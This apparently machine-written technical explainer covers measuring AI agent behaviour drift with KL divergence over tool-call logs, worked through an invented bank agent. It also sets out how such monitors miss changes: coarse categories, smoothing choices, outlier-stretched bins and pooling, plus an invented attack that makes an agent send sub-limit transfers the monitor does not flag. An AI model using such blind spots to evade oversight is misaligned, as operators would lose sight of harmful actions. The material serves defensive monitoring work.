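# KL divergence from a recorded baseline as a runtime measure of AI agent behaviour

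## What is being compared: agent logs, a baseline and KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another. To apply it to an AI agent's logs, the operator records how often the agent takes each kind of action during a period treated as normal, does the same for the past hour or day, and computes the divergence between the two. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calculation uses only the logs, so the operator doesn't need access to the language model behind the agent.

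### The agent and its log

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Take an invented example. A bank runs a customer-service agent with five tools: search the customer database, read a record, write to a record, send a message, delete a record. A customer writes that she has moved and wants her old address removed. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again until the job is done. The log might look like this:

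```
09:14:02  execute_tool search   query="customer 4471"       180 ms  ok
09:14:03  execute_tool read     record=4471/addresses        95 ms  ok
09:14:07  execute_tool write    record=4471/addresses/new   140 ms  ok
09:14:09  execute_tool delete   record=4471/addresses/old   120 ms  ok
09:14:12  execute_tool send     to="customer 4471"          210 ms  ok
```

Records like these, of the tool calls, arguments, errors, durations and outputs that a running system produces, are called telemetry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has drafted common field names for them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires each record of a call to an agent to name the operation and the model's provider. It also provides fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the class of any error and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).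 The chat history and system instructions are opt-in, so a log can hold a complete list of actions and none of the conversation. An operator counts the labels of the tool calls. The suggested label is "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name, as in the lines above, according to the documentation of Axiom, a software vendor.

The format is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. If an upgrade renames a label, one category disappears from the counts and another appears, even though the agent behaves as before.

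The operator sorts logged events into fixed categories so that they can be counted. For the bank, the five tool names are enough. The baseline is the set of category frequencies over a period that the operator has chosen to treat as normal, and the window is the set of frequencies in the recent stretch of log. The calculation works the same way whether or not the agent behaved well during the baseline period, and however long that period was. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), which simulates an agent with six tools, builds its baseline from 50 steps, with 75% of calls going to safe tools, 20% to borderline ones and 5% to risky ones, and later examines the last 50 steps of a 300-step run. Five per cent of 50 steps is two or three calls, which is weak evidence of how often that agent normally does something risky.

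Comparing frequencies is useful because an operator who rents a model from another company cannot inspect its internals and may not learn when it changes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same; for example, it may invent fewer facts and refuse more requests. OpenTelemetry warns that even the log's provider field may differ from the actual provider, because some services pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere. Arigbabu (2026) argues in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* that task success, latency and cost give limited visibility into how an agent behaves, such as how heavily it relies on a few tools. The bank's agent could close the same number of customer requests each day while deleting ten times as many records, which would show up in a count of deletions but not in the success rate.

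### The definition

Let P stand for the window and Q for the baseline, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of events that fall in category x. The KL divergence of the window from the baseline is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all categories and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is then the nat. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

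KL divergence is the average extra surprise, over the events that occurred, for someone who expected the baseline rather than the window's actual distribution. Information theory measures the surprise of an event as the negative logarithm of the probability someone had given it, so an event they were certain of carries no surprise and one they thought rare carries a lot. For example, the bank's tools can be grouped into looking (search and read) and acting (write, send and delete). In the baseline, 90% of calls are looking and 10% are acting, while in the window the split is 50/50. Someone who expects the baseline has a surprise of 0.105 nats at each looking call and 2.303 nats at each acting call, an average of 1.204 over the window. Someone who expected the 50/50 split would average 0.693. The difference, 0.511 nats per event, is D(P‖Q).

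Individual terms of the sum can be negative. Here, looking calls have become rarer than in the baseline, so their term is −0.294. But the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The 0.693 in that example, the average surprise for someone who knows the true frequencies, is the entropy of the window. Arigbabu proposes such entropies, including one for tool use, as separate signals. Entropy is calculated from one distribution, without a baseline. If the bank's agent went from 90% looking and 10% acting to 10% looking and 90% acting, the entropy would be 0.325 nats both before and after, while the KL divergence from the baseline would be 1.758 nats. An operator who wants to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed therefore needs the baseline as well.

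Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, presented their work as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information. The purpose was statistical: the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, places the measure in the problem of discrimination, which is the problem of telling from which of two populations a sample came. That origin gives the number a second reading. Each event in the window contributes, on average, D(P‖Q) nats of evidence that the log came from P and not from Q. At 0.511 nats per event, ten independent events add up to about 5.1 nats, and the window's frequencies then explain the log about 165 times better than the baseline's do. (An agent's actions are seldom independent, since a read usually follows a search, so the factor is an idealisation.)

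### Why "distance" is a loose word

KL divergence, which writers on monitoring often call the distance from normal, lacks two properties of a mathematical distance. Its value can change when the two distributions are swapped, and it can be larger than the sum of the divergences from the first distribution to a third and from the third to the second.

In the two-category example, D(P‖Q) is 0.511 nats. The reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is 0.368 nats and measures the extra surprise at baseline events for someone who expected the window's distribution. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, so a published figure is incomplete without its direction.

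The directions also differ in what makes them infinite. If the baseline period contained no deletions and the window contains one, the formula for D(P‖Q) divides by zero and the result is infinite. Operators usually avoid this by smoothing, which gives unseen categories a small positive probability. In the opposite case, where the baseline contained deletions and the window has none, the deletion term of D(P‖Q) is zero and the total stays finite.

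As an example of the detour problem, suppose the share of acting calls rises from 10% in January to 30% in February and 50% in March. February diverges from January by 0.154 nats and March from February by 0.087, which add up to 0.241. Measured directly, March diverges from January by 0.511 nats, more than twice that sum. This happens because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so two short steps add up to less than one long one. A bank that replaced its baseline every month would see two modest numbers and miss the size of the total change.

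The choice of direction determines which changes stand out. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes the divergence as sensitive to new modes appearing when the recent data comes first, and to old modes disappearing when the baseline comes first. (The paper reverses the letters used here, with p for the baseline and q for the recent data.) If the bank's deletions rise from 1% to 10% of calls, D(P‖Q) is 0.144 nats. If they fall from 10% to 1%, it is 0.071, about half as much. Even if a call that made up 10% of the baseline disappears and the remaining calls keep their proportions, D(P‖Q) reaches only 0.105. This is a weakness when the missing call was a safeguard, such as reading a customer's record before changing it.

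Ba nevertheless makes the order with recent data first the default. This order corresponds to the standard likelihood-ratio test, and operators mostly want to know whether current data have moved away from the reference. The argument holds up well for agents, because new or suddenly frequent actions are usually the more urgent worry.

The order of the arguments still varies in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short drift detector for deployment logs, where drift means any change in the logged distribution over time, whatever its cause. The code puts the training data first, so it computes D(Q‖P) in the notation used here, and by default it flags any value above 0.10. For the rise in deletions from 1% to 10%, it would return 0.071, which is too low to be flagged. Swapping the arguments would give 0.144, and the detector would flag the change.

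### Jensen–Shannon divergence and the population stability index

Two relatives of KL divergence remove the question of direction, and both are common in work on drift. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

Every category that occurs in either distribution also occurs in M, so JS divergence never involves division by zero. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit), reached when the two distributions have no category in common. Its square root is a true distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

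The population stability index (PSI), long used in credit scoring, adds the two directions of KL divergence together:

PSI(P, Q) = Σ ( P(x) − Q(x) ) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P).

Ba describes the population stability index as the dominant tool in industrial practice, where users compare its value with customary cut-offs. The index is symmetric as long as the categories are fixed in advance, as tool names are. For continuous quantities such as response times, analysts often create the categories by dividing the baseline into equal portions. Swapping the baseline and the window then moves the category boundaries and changes the result.

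All four numbers below describe the same change, from 90% looking and 10% acting to an even split.

| Measure | Value in nats | Upper limit | Infinite when |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | 0.511 | none | the window has a category that the baseline lacks |
| D(Q‖P) | 0.368 | none | the baseline has a category that the window lacks |
| PSI | 0.879 | none | either has a category that the other lacks |
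| JS divergence | 0.102 | 0.693 | never |

Ba recommends JS divergence as the default where some categories are small, since small categories are likely to have a count of zero. However, JS divergence rises only slightly when an agent does something new. If the bank's agent had never deleted a record and deletions now make up 1% of its calls, JS divergence is 0.0035 nats, while D(P‖Q) without smoothing is infinite. The JS value is too small for an operator who regards a first deletion as an emergency, and an infinite value is of little use on a chart.

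The fixed maximum of JS divergence also makes mistakes over units easier to catch. *Qualixar OS* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, uses JS divergence to monitor the scores given by its automated judges, and suspends a judge from voting when the value exceeds 0.877. The formula printed with that threshold does not specify the base of the logarithm. If the software uses nats, the check can never suspend a judge, because 0.877 is above the maximum. In bits, the threshold is reachable but very high. For example, a judge that gave only pass or fail verdicts and exactly reversed their shares would have to go from passing over 98% of cases to passing under 2% to exceed it.

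### The KL penalty in training

KL divergence also has a different use in training language models. Developers who tune a model by reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to a frozen earlier copy, called the reference model. The penalty is a multiple of the divergence between the two models. To compute it, developers compare the probabilities that the models give to the next token after the same text, so they need access to both models.

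The log-based measure compares counts of actions from two periods, which may involve different customers, and does not affect the agent's behaviour. Its baseline is recorded activity rather than a model. A divergence of half a nat per tool call therefore measures something different from a divergence of half a nat per token. A model that stayed close to its reference throughout training can still produce a large divergence in the bank's log if the bank rewrites the agent's instructions or its customers start asking for something new.

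## How the number is computed from a log

An operator computes the divergence from a log in seven steps: choose the events, fix the categories, choose a baseline period and record the agent's configuration, count the events in each category, smooth the counts, compute the sum, and list each category's term. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code, but the choices before it can change the result severalfold, so two operators can report different numbers from the same log without either making a mistake.

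### Events and categories

Arigbabu treats an agent's run as an ordered list of events, which may be tool calls, model calls, planning steps, intermediate actions, observations or final responses. Computing a separate distribution for each kind of event is usually better than counting them all together, which gives shares that are hard to interpret. For example, if a new model plans more often, every tool's share falls even though the agent uses its tools as before. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe a monitor called RiskGate that computes one divergence over the last 200 tool calls and another over the last 300 transaction outcomes. They suggest adding durations, costs and error codes later.

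For the bank, one event is one tool call, but the operator still needs a rule for calls that the surrounding software blocks. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook with the drift detector, recommends logging both the action a system proposed and the action it carried out, because a system trained on a log of proposals would learn from actions that never happened. Logging both also matters for monitoring. If the bank's model starts requesting ten times as many deletions and the software blocks all the extra ones, the increase appears only in the count of requested calls. The operator also needs a rule for retries, because when the software repeats a failed search three times, the log holds four searches but the model requested only one.

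The baseline and the window must use the same categories, so the list has to be complete before counting starts. *KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) describes a governance layer for agents whose evidence log allows seven kinds of entry, including prompts, tool calls, tool results and human decisions. The software keeps its lists closed and uses an "unknown" category for anything outside them. A similar "other" category would catch a tool that the bank adds next month. Closed lists still need upkeep. The paper's worked example, a loan application, contains an eighth kind of entry, a governance verdict.

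Categories can also be too coarse. RiskGate's categories combine the tool with the customer's tier, and Marín and Chaudhary trace an invented fraud through them. An attacker makes an agent send five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under a $5,000 limit that would trigger a second approval. The divergence reaches only about 0.002 bits, against an alarm threshold of 0.085, because transfers already made up a fifth of the baseline and a few more barely change the shares. What gives the fraud away is the amounts and the destination, which the categories leave out. A separate rule that adds up transfers to one destination blocks the fifth. (The figures are calculations from assumed inputs, and the paper leaves measured tests to later work.)

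Splitting transfers by amount would make such a pattern easier to find. Merging categories can lower the divergence but never raise it, so finer categories are in principle less likely to hide a change. However, each finer category contains fewer calls, which makes the estimate of its share less certain.

### The baseline and the configuration record

A baseline should be long enough to include the rare actions that are part of the agent's normal behaviour. If an action makes up 0.1% of normal calls and calls are independent, a baseline of 1,000 calls has a 37% chance of containing none. With 5,000 calls, the chance is under 1%. The baseline should also cover the ordinary cycle of the work, because a Sunday window compared with a weekday baseline would mostly show what customers ask for at weekends. A baseline becomes outdated as the business changes, so the operator should store its dates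 with the counts.

The operator should also record the model, the prompt and the tool versions. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a divergence followed a change the bank made. Quadri argues that a one-line edit to a system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) can alter an agent's behaviour without showing up in ordinary monitoring. KYA therefore computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, over 18 configuration fields, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. It keeps every version in a history that only allows additions. When the fingerprint changes, KYA flags the changed fields for an operator to review.

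The bank could store such a fingerprint with the baseline counts and each window. Any difference between the two fingerprints would be an obvious place to look for the cause of a divergence. A window that spans an update mixes two versions of the agent, so the operator should split it at the time of the update.

An agent can change even when its fingerprints match, because Quadri's method leaves out provider-side changes in the model's behaviour and changes in the tools' environment or the documents the agent retrieves. The action counts might still move after such a change, so it is worth recording both the fingerprints and the counts.

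### The bank's figures

The bank's baseline contains 1,000 tool calls and a later window contains 500. All the counts are invented. The last two columns give the terms of the KL divergence in each direction, in nats.

| Tool | Baseline calls | Q | Window calls | P | P ln(P/Q) | Q ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 500 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.40 | −0.0893 | 0.1116 |
| read | 300 | 0.30 | 150 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
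| write | 150 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.0575 | −0.0432 |
| send | 40 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.0555 | −0.0277 |
| delete | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.0139 | −0.0069 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 1 | **0.0376** | **0.0338** |

The divergence of the window from the baseline, D(P‖Q), is 0.0376 nats, or 0.054 bits. The reverse, D(Q‖P), is 0.0338 nats. Their sum is the population stability index, 0.071. To compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the operator averages the two columns of shares, which gives 45%, 30%, 17.5%, 6% and 1.5%. The window diverges from that average by 0.0084 nats and the baseline by 0.0093. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the sum of these two values, 0.0088 nats.

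These values are small even though the shares of messages and deletions both doubled in the window, because both actions were rare and D(P‖Q) weights each log-ratio by the category's share of the window. Judging whether 0.0376 is more than sampling alone would produce requires the number of calls as well as the shares.

Ba works through a similar calculation for a banking chatbot that receives 5,000 messages a week. From one week to the next, questions about balances rise from 25% to 33% of messages, requests to block a card stay at 22%, transfers fall from 20% to 18%, billing falls from 18% to 15%, and other requests fall from 15% to 12%. In that order, the five terms are −0.0694, 0, 0.0211, 0.0328 and 0.0335, which add up to 0.0180 nats. Ba recommends putting recent data first, but this example puts the earlier week first, so the category that grew has the negative term. The other order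 gives 0.0185 nats. Because the categories are customers' requests, the number measures a workload shift, a change in the mix of tasks that arrive, and not how the chatbot responded.

### Listing each category's term

The total shows how far the shares moved overall, but an operator investigating the drift also needs to know which actions moved. Ba proposes dividing each term's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values. A category counts as part of the drift if its portion exceeds 2/r, where r is the number of categories. With five categories, the cut-off is 40%.

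This rule picks out only search when applied to the bank's D(P‖Q), with 41%, compared with 27% for write, 26% for send and 6% for delete. The result is awkward because search is the only tool whose share fell, which may simply reflect the growth of the others. Common categories tend to have large positive or negative terms, which partly cancel in the total.

There is a simple correction. Since both sets of shares add up to 1, the operator can subtract P(x) from each term and add Q(x) without changing the total:

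P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) − P(x) + Q(x).

Each corrected term is zero when the two shares are equal and positive otherwise. For the bank, the terms are 0.0155 for send, 0.0107 for search, 0.0075 for write and 0.0039 for delete, so the doubling of messages now contributes the most, 41%. Deletions still contribute the least among the tools whose shares changed. The terms rank actions only by their effect on the total, so a bank that worries about deletions should read their share directly.

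Even a good rule needs a lot of data to identify the right categories. Ba simulated a change of 0.05 nats concentrated in two of five categories. The method picked exactly those two in 61% of runs with 500 observations in each sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000. The test for whether anything had changed already gave a clear result at 500, so a window long enough to raise an alarm may be too short to show which categories changed.

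### Actions that the baseline lacks

Suppose the bank's agent also has an export tool that it never used in the baseline, and that exports make up 1% of a window. The export term is 0.01 × ln(0.01 / Q(export)). Q(export) is zero, so the operator has to replace it with some positive number, and that number largely determines the result.

| Smoothing rule | Baseline probability of an export | Export term (nats) |
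|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor of 10⁻¹² | 0.000000000001 | 0.230 |
| Fixed floor of 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.092 |
| Half a count added to each category | 0.00050 | 0.030 |
| One count added to each category | 0.00099 | 0.023 |

The same exports contribute ten times as much under the first rule as under the last. With the lowest floor, this term alone is six times the whole divergence in the bank's original example. Every further tenfold cut in the floor adds 0.023 nats, although nothing about the agent has changed. The effect is even stronger in a short window, where a single export among 200 calls adds 0.11 nats under a floor of 10⁻¹².

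*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an aviation paper, uses KL divergence to check whether test data cover the conditions that a system should handle. It gives each empty bin in the observed data a fixed floor probability of 10⁻⁶, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The target distribution comes first in the calculation, so the floor applies to conditions that the tests missed. An operator looking for new actions would instead apply the floor to actions missing from the baseline.

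Adding counts has a better justification than a fixed floor, because it takes account of how much the operator has observed. If N is the number of calls in the baseline, n(x) the number in category x, k the number of categories and a the added count, the smoothed share is

Q(x) = ( n(x) + a ) / ( N + a k ).

Adding half a count gives an export that never occurred in 1,000 calls a probability of 0.05%. If it never occurred in 100,000 calls, the probability drops to 0.0005% and the export term rises from 0.030 to 0.076 nats. This increase is appropriate because a new export is more surprising after a longer record without one. The adjustment has little effect on categories that did occur. Adding half a count to each of the original five changes the bank's divergence from 0.0376 to 0.0366.

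This method can hide new behaviour when the baseline is short. Marín and Chaudhary start from 100 calls, divided 70, 20 and 10 among three tools, and obtain a reference of 68.9%, 20.4% and 10.7%, which is what adding one to each count produces. Under the same rule, a fourth tool that the agent had never used would have a reference share of almost 1%. If it then made up 1% of the calls in a window, its term would be 0.0004 nats, which would add almost nothing to the total.

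RiskGate can also fill gaps by mixing a customer segment's baseline with the baseline for all customers. For tool calls, the segment's baseline has a weight of n/(n + 300), where n is the segment's number of calls. If the bank had 100 calls from business customers, none of them deletions, and deletions made up 1% of calls overall, the segment's weight would be one quarter and its mixed baseline for deletions would be 0.75%. The constant 300 is a design choice that Marín and Chaudhary recommend checking against each deployment's traffic. Mixing makes sense only if business customers resemble the rest. If the agent should never delete their records, the mixed baseline would make a deletion look normal.

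These rules all still require judgement, so anyone reporting a divergence should state the smoothing rule and the direction. An operator who cares about a first export in itself should list new actions separately, however much they add to the sum.

### Durations and output lengths

Tool names are already categories, so the operator can count them directly. Durations and output lengths fall on a continuous scale, which the operator has to divide into bins before counting.

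Bista's drift detector does this in about ten lines of code. For each measured quantity, it finds the smallest and largest values in the combined training and deployment data, divides that range into 30 bins of equal width, and computes the density of each dataset in each bin. It adds 10⁻⁸ to every density and rescales the results to sum to 1. It then computes the divergence with the training data as the first argument and compares it with a default threshold of 0.10 nats. The book presents its listings as templates for experiments, not finished software, and this one has two side effects that matter in practice.

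A single outlier can hide a change in behaviour by stretching the range that the bins divide. If most of the bank's calls take under five seconds but one times out after 300, each bin becomes ten seconds wide and nearly all the calls fall into the first bin. The agent could then slow down from one second to five per call, and the divergence would remain close to zero.

The other comes from adding the constant to densities, which depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose durations run from 0 to 3 seconds, 1% of the training data lie in a bin that is empty in deployment, and the other bins keep their proportions. In seconds, the bins are 0.1 wide, the empty bin gets an effective probability of 10⁻⁹, and the code returns 0.151. In milliseconds, the bins are 100 wide, the effective probability is 10⁻⁶, and the code returns 0.082. The same calls therefore exceed the threshold when measured in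 seconds but fall below it when measured in milliseconds.

An operator can avoid both effects by choosing the bin edges once from the baseline, leaving the first and last bins open-ended, and smoothing the counts. The choice of edges still matters. Ba cites Tom's (2023) objection that binning adds noise and discards information, and that with a single bin the population stability index is always zero. Ba replies that the objection does not apply to categories fixed in advance. This reply is convincing for tool names, but fixing the edges of a duration scale in advance still loses the differences within each bin.

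KL divergence also ignores the order of the bins. If five duration bins each hold 20% of baseline calls, and half the calls in the fastest bin move to another, the divergence is 0.052 nats whether they move to the second-fastest bin or the slowest. A bank that wants to know how much slower its agent has become should also look at the median duration and the slowest few per cent of calls.

### Free text

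Messages to customers rarely repeat word for word, so the operator needs to group similar messages before counting them. A classifier can label each message, for example as an answer, a question, a refusal or an apology. Alternatively, the operator can use an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The operator groups the baseline messages into clusters, keeps the cluster centres, and assigns each new message to the cluster with the nearest centre.

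*Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) uses clusters in this way. It asks language models to infer a scientific method from increasing amounts of a paper's text, groups the answers by algorithm, and compares the distributions between stages. The study stresses that the distributions need a consistent set of categories. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence because an answer may appear at one stage and be absent at another.

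For monitoring, consistency means using the same classifier, or the same embedding model and cluster centres, for the baseline and every window. If the supplier updates the classifier, the same messages may get different labels. The operator then has to relabel the baseline with the new version, which is possible only if the bank kept the text. The configuration record should therefore include the classifier's version.

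Classification errors also shrink the divergence, even when the error rates are the same in both periods. Suppose an agent's refusals rise from 2% to 10% of messages, a divergence of 0.084 nats. If the classifier recognises 80% of refusals and wrongly labels 5% of other messages as refusals, the measured share rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. The measured divergence is then 0.024 nats, less than a third of the true value. Checking a sample of labels by hand would at least show how common the errors are.

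### The order of actions

Frequencies contain no information about order. An agent that gets approval and then transfers money has the same counts as one that transfers the money and asks for approval afterwards.

To compare order, the operator counts transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive actions. Let P(b|a) be the share of cases in the window in which action b comes next after action a, and let P(a) be the share of all the window's transitions that start from a. With Q(b|a) defined in the same way for the baseline, the transition divergence is

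Σₐ P(a) Σ_b P(b|a) ln( P(b|a) / Q(b|a) ).

The inner sum is an ordinary KL divergence between two probability distributions over the agent's next action. The outer sum averages that divergence over the preceding actions.

Suppose the bank gives its agent two more tools, one to obtain approval and one to transfer money, and looks at 100 jobs in each period. Every job contains one approval and one transfer. Approval comes first in 95 of the baseline jobs and 80 of the jobs in the window. The table also includes markers for the start and end of each job.

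| From | To | Q(b\|a) | P(b\|a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | approval | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| start | transfer | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| approval | transfer | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| approval | end | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| transfer | end | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| transfer | approval | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both logs contain 100 approvals and 100 transfers, so the frequency divergence is zero. Each pair of rows of transition probabilities contributes 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.95) = 0.140 nats before weighting, so the weighted average is also 0.140 nats. Only the transition divergence reflects the fourfold increase in transfers without prior approval.

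The start and end markers are essential because they separate the jobs. If the operator joined the jobs into one stream, a log of approval, transfer, approval, transfer would have almost the same transitions as a log of transfer, approval, transfer, approval, even though the steps in every job were reversed.

The formula is a simplified version of the chain rule for KL divergence. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) applies the rule to complete runs of two agents. Each step contributes the divergence between the agents' probabilities for the next action given everything that has happened so far, averaged over the histories that the first agent encounters. The divergence between the runs is the sum of these contributions. Both agents face the same environment, so the probabilities of its responses cancel.

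An operator with only a log has neither those probabilities nor enough identical histories to estimate them, so the transition measure uses only the last action instead of the whole history. This can make it count the same choice more than once. In the approval example, each job involves one choice of order, which contributes 0.140 nats, and the first action settles what follows. Adding up the measure over the job's three transitions would count that choice three times and give 0.419 nats. The environment may also differ between two periods of a real log. If the bank's search tool starts failing, the agent will more often follow one search with another, even if its way of working has not changed.

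Some authors leave out the weights. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares what simulated agents have learned about a grid world with the world's true transition probabilities, and adds up the divergences for all starting states equally. This suits its aim of testing whether an agent has learned the effects of an action everywhere. In an unweighted sum over a bank's log, a tool used twice would count as much as one used a thousand times.

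Transition tables also need far more data than lists of frequencies. A frequency list for the bank's original five tools has five categories, but a transition table with start and end markers has six rows of six possible next steps. The baseline contains only ten deletions, so the row for deletion has only ten transitions. Smoothing adds half a count to each of the row's six cells, and these three added counts make up 23% of the row's new total. If the operator kept track of the last two actions, the number of rows would rise from 6 to 31, and the row for a deletion that follows a message might well be empty.

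## Why no access to the model is needed, and what is lost without it

The frequency divergence and the transition divergence both start from counts in a log, so neither depends on how the model works inside. People usually call this "model-agnostic", but they use the term for three claims of very different strength: that the formula takes only counts, that the operator needs nothing from inside the model, and that the same monitor still works after a change of model or vendor.

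### What "model-agnostic" can mean

The formula uses only counts, so it gives the same result for the same shares whether they come from a language model, a fixed script or a human clerk with the bank's five tools. The comparison requires only a common list of categories, a direction of comparison and a smoothing rule.

The operator also doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs) or token probabilities. The operator does need a record of the model's actions, written by software outside the model. Tool calls suit this well, because the model can only request a deletion and the bank's own software carries it out. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written at the bank Barclays, describes an agent-governance framework whose rules run on logged events and don't depend on a particular model or vendor.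 Its threat model still assumes that at least the agent's actions reach the log.

The monitor's code will still run after a change of model or vendor, but its result keeps its meaning only if the new system logs the same events under the same names. Output length is better recorded in characters than in tokens, because vendors split text into tokens differently. A new model may need 20% more tokens for the same reply, and with a baseline of token counts the monitor would show a change even though customers receive replies of the same length.

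After a switch to a new agent, the baseline still describes the old one. This is useful for the first few windows, because the divergence shows how differently the new agent uses the tools. Once the bank has accepted the new agent, the bank needs to record a new baseline. A vendor may also switch models without announcing it. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, so a change in the response field can show when this happened, provided that the vendor returns a specific version name.

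### Token probabilities and logged samples

Someone with access to two models can give both the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token, as the KL penalty does in training. This gives the exact divergence at that point in the text, and averaging over many texts gives the divergence between the models on those texts. The method requires two working models with a shared vocabulary and an interface that returns the probabilities. If the vendor has retired the old model and nobody saved its probabilities, the comparison is no longer possible.

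A log records outcomes but not probabilities, so the operator has to estimate the probabilities from repeated events, which takes far more data than reading them from the model. If the probability of a deletion in one kind of situation rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the models' probabilities would show the tripling even if no deletion took place. In the logs, 1,000 independent calls from each period would contain an average of one deletion before the rise and three after it. More than 20% of the time, the later sample would contain no more deletions than the earlier one.

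Exact situations also rarely repeat, since two customers hardly ever write the same message. The log therefore usually holds only one action for each situation, and the operator has to pool actions from many situations. Pooling hides changes that cancel out. Suppose the bank's agent handles equal numbers of large and small transfers. It used to ask for approval on 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, and now it does the opposite. It asks for approval on half of all transfers in both periods, so the pooled divergence is zero, even though the divergence within each size is 1.758 nats.

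*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the general rule behind this example, which is that the divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average of the separate divergences, as long as both averages use the same weights. The bank could recover the lost information by counting large and small transfers separately, but it would have to know that size mattered.

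Token probabilities have gaps too, because they describe the models on chosen texts, without the customers, tools or surrounding software. If the bank's search tool starts failing and the agent searches three times for every record, the model's probabilities for any given text stay the same, but the tool-call shares in the log change. The log is therefore the better guide to what has happened to the bank's records, although it is worse than the probabilities for judging what the model might do in situations that have not yet come up.

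### Why merging categories never raises the divergence

The proof that merging never raises the divergence is short. Take two categories with window shares p₁ and p₂ and baseline shares q₁ and q₂. Write p for p₁ + p₂ and q for q₁ + q₂. Rearranging the logarithms gives

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) = p ln(p/q) + p × D(within),

where D(within) is the KL divergence between the window's split of the merged category, p₁/p and p₂/p, and the baseline's split, q₁/q and q₂/q. The left side is what the two categories contribute separately, and p ln(p/q) is what they contribute after merging. D(within) is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative, which means that the merged term is never the larger. Any coarser set of categories is the result of a series of such mergers.

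If the bank merges search and write, the merged category has 65% of the baseline calls and 60% of the window's. Its term in the divergence is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.65), or −0.0480. Adding the terms for send (0.0555) and delete (0.0139) gives a total of 0.0213 nats, down from 0.0376 when search and write are separate. The lost 0.0163 nats comes from the change inside the merged category, where writes rose from 23% to 33% of calls. D(within) for that change is 0.0272, and multiplying it by the category's 0.60 share of the window gives 0.0163.

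Merging send and delete instead would lose nothing, because both shares doubled. Merging categories hides only changes in their proportions relative to each other.

Some other plausible measures lack this property. The sum of squared differences between the bank's shares is 0.0142. If the bank merges write, send and delete into one category, the sum rises to 0.0200, because all three shares grew and their growth is added together before squaring. The same merger lowers the KL divergence to 0.0324. Both measures belong to a family called Bregman divergences. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025), a paper on measuring segregation, cites a theorem that, with three or more categories, KL divergence and its multiples are the only members of this family that processing the data can never raise. Jensen–Shannon divergence and the population stability index are outside the family,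 but they also have the property because both are sums of KL divergences.

The full result, known as the data-processing inequality, covers processing that involves chance as well as merging, as long as the same probabilities apply to both distributions (Van Erven and Harremoës). A classifier that mislabels a fixed share of refusals processes data in this way, which is why its errors shrank the divergence in the earlier example. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains the inequality as meaning that transforming the data can only reduce the ability to tell two distributions apart.

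A log is a processed version of what the agent did. It may record a call only as "write", omitting its arguments, the text that led to it and its effects. *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy* (2025) applies the inequality to an analogous problem in physics. The divergence between complete trajectories of a system is at least as large as the divergence between quantities computed from them, since different trajectories can give the same quantities. Similarly, the true divergence between tool-name frequencies is no larger than the divergence between complete descriptions of the calls.

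A log-based value is therefore a lower limit on how far the full behaviours differ. If tool use has diverged by half a nat per call, the complete calls have diverged by at least that much. A value near zero doesn't rule out a large difference, because the change may lie in details that the categories omit. Finer categories bring the value closer to the full divergence, and Van Erven and Harremoës prove that some finite set of categories brings it as close as desired. However, an operator would need enough calls to estimate each category's share.

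The limit holds for the true frequencies, but an estimate from samples can exceed it. Two samples from an unchanged agent rarely match exactly, so the estimated divergence is usually above zero even when the true divergence is zero. Smoothing can also make the estimate too high, for example when the baseline happens to miss a normal action and the floor assigned to that action is very low.

### Dependence on the instrumentation

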